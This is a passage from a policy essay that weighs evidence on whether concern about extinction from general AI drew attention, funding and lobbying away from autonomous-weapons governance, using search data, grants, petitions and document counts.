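The clearest sign of displacement is that the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report dropped bias, privacy and other subjects covered in the 2025 edition. But neither edition had a section on autonomous weapons, so the change did not reduce coverage of them.

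The Paris and New Delhi summit texts dropped loss of control, so if one subject crowded out another at those summits, general AI was the one crowded out.

### Searches, grants and lobbying

After the risk of human extinction from AI became a prominent subject in spring 2023, Google searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and "copyright" rose above their level in the months since ChatGPT's release. Searches for "lethal autonomous weapons" fell by about half a standard deviation, a measure of how much the figures usually vary.

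Crowding out could explain that fall, but so could other causes. The first international summit on military AI, in February 2023, may have temporarily raised searches in the earlier months. A simple statistical model that controls for general interest in AI also provides no clear evidence that fear of extinction caused the fall. In the model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction was associated with a rise of 0.1 in searches about autonomous weapons, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.16 to a rise of 0.30. The model can't account for events such as the summit, so this is weak evidence both for and against crowding out.

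Funding for work on bias and labour continued, and some of it grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. The foundations may have been responding to the surge of interest in AI that the pause letter helped to create. If so, the fear of extinction indirectly helped to fund critics of that fear.

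None of those grants was for work on autonomous weapons. A foundation that supports research on bias has different priorities from one that supports disarmament, so its spending can't show whether weapons campaigners missed out on funding. The most useful comparison would be within a funder that supports both weapons and general AI work.

Research funding can also influence debates about weapons, regardless of how much attention general AI gets. Current Affairs complains that the AI ethics movement makes "essentially no mention" of war while it worries about rogue superintelligence, and attributes this mostly to who funds research. The US Defense Department spent more than $3 billion on basic research in 2022, and researchers who depend on that money have little reason to write that their work could help kill people. The magazine offers no count of what AI ethicists write about, and its claim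 is too sweeping, since eight of the 22 guidelines Hagendorff reviewed discussed military or dual-use problems. His review also predates the 2023 letters, so they cannot have caused the gaps he found.

Lobbying is harder to measure, partly because American lobbying reports list the subjects a company raised but not how much it spent on each. In 2023 the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit backed by Open Philanthropy, was placing AI specialists in congressional offices. Critics reasonably saw this as influence for people who worried about extreme risks. The placements show that those people gained access, but not that anyone working on weapons lost it.

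### Newer evidence from 2025 and 2026

By late 2025 some campaigners doubted that warnings of extinction held the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write that such warnings had not produced "sustained mobilization", partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They found that concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. Some of them work for organisations that want the public to engage with AI policy, so they had a practical reason to look for effective messages.

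On the other hand, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence had collected about 134,000 signatures by 2026, compared with about 32,000 for the pause letter. Signing takes little effort and commits nobody to further action, so this doesn't really contradict Trippenbach and colleagues, but it suggests that more people were willing to support a strong demand about general AI than in 2023.

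A message that fails to move the public could still draw officials' attention away from other subjects. In 2023, the heads of AI companies reached ministers without the help of a mass movement.

Hung and colleagues' count of US federal documents looks like a better test, but they published totals for the whole period from 2020 to early 2026. Those totals can't show whether coverage of one danger rose as coverage of the other fell. Sorting the documents by year would help, although the weapons category would still mix drones with malware.

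### The same figures, two conclusions

People could still disagree about what even yearly counts show. As a made-up example, suppose that 20 of the 100 AI policy documents published in one year discuss autonomous weapons, and that a few years later governments publish 200 documents, of which 30 do. The number of documents on weapons has grown by half, but their share has fallen from 20% to 15%.

Autonomous weapons now appear in a smaller share of governance documents, though the number of documents that discuss them has grown. Someone who thinks general AI is a distraction will cite the smaller share, because a minister who reads only ten documents is now less likely to read about the weapons. The larger number will be cited by those who think attention to both subjects can grow together, since more people are writing about weapons. Both sides are correct about the figures, but neither has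 shown what caused the change.

The fall might come entirely from new publishers. Suppose 80 of the 200 documents come from institutes that governments created to study general AI, and none of those 80 mention weapons. The original publishers then produced the other 120, including all 30 on weapons, so weapons' share of their documents has risen from 20% to 25%. In that case, general AI has not displaced weapons in their work. But if the new institutes drew their staff from the disarmament ministry, general AI may have diverted a lot of effort from weapons, which a count of documents would not show.

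To show crowding out, researchers would have to track a limited resource over time, such as staff hours, meeting time or grant money. The data should show that work on weapons fell after work on general AI rose, and fell further in organisations that took up general AI than in similar ones that did not. Minutes or interviews could then show whether managers moved people from one subject to the other or cut the weapons work for another reason.

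The Future of Life Institute would be a good first case to study because it has campaigned for years on both autonomous weapons and the risks of general AI. If its spending on autonomous weapons fell after March 2023, and its managers said they had needed the money for work on superintelligence, that would be direct evidence of crowding out in one organisation. If its spending on both rose, that would show that even an organisation that fears extinction from AI can expand its work on autonomous weapons.
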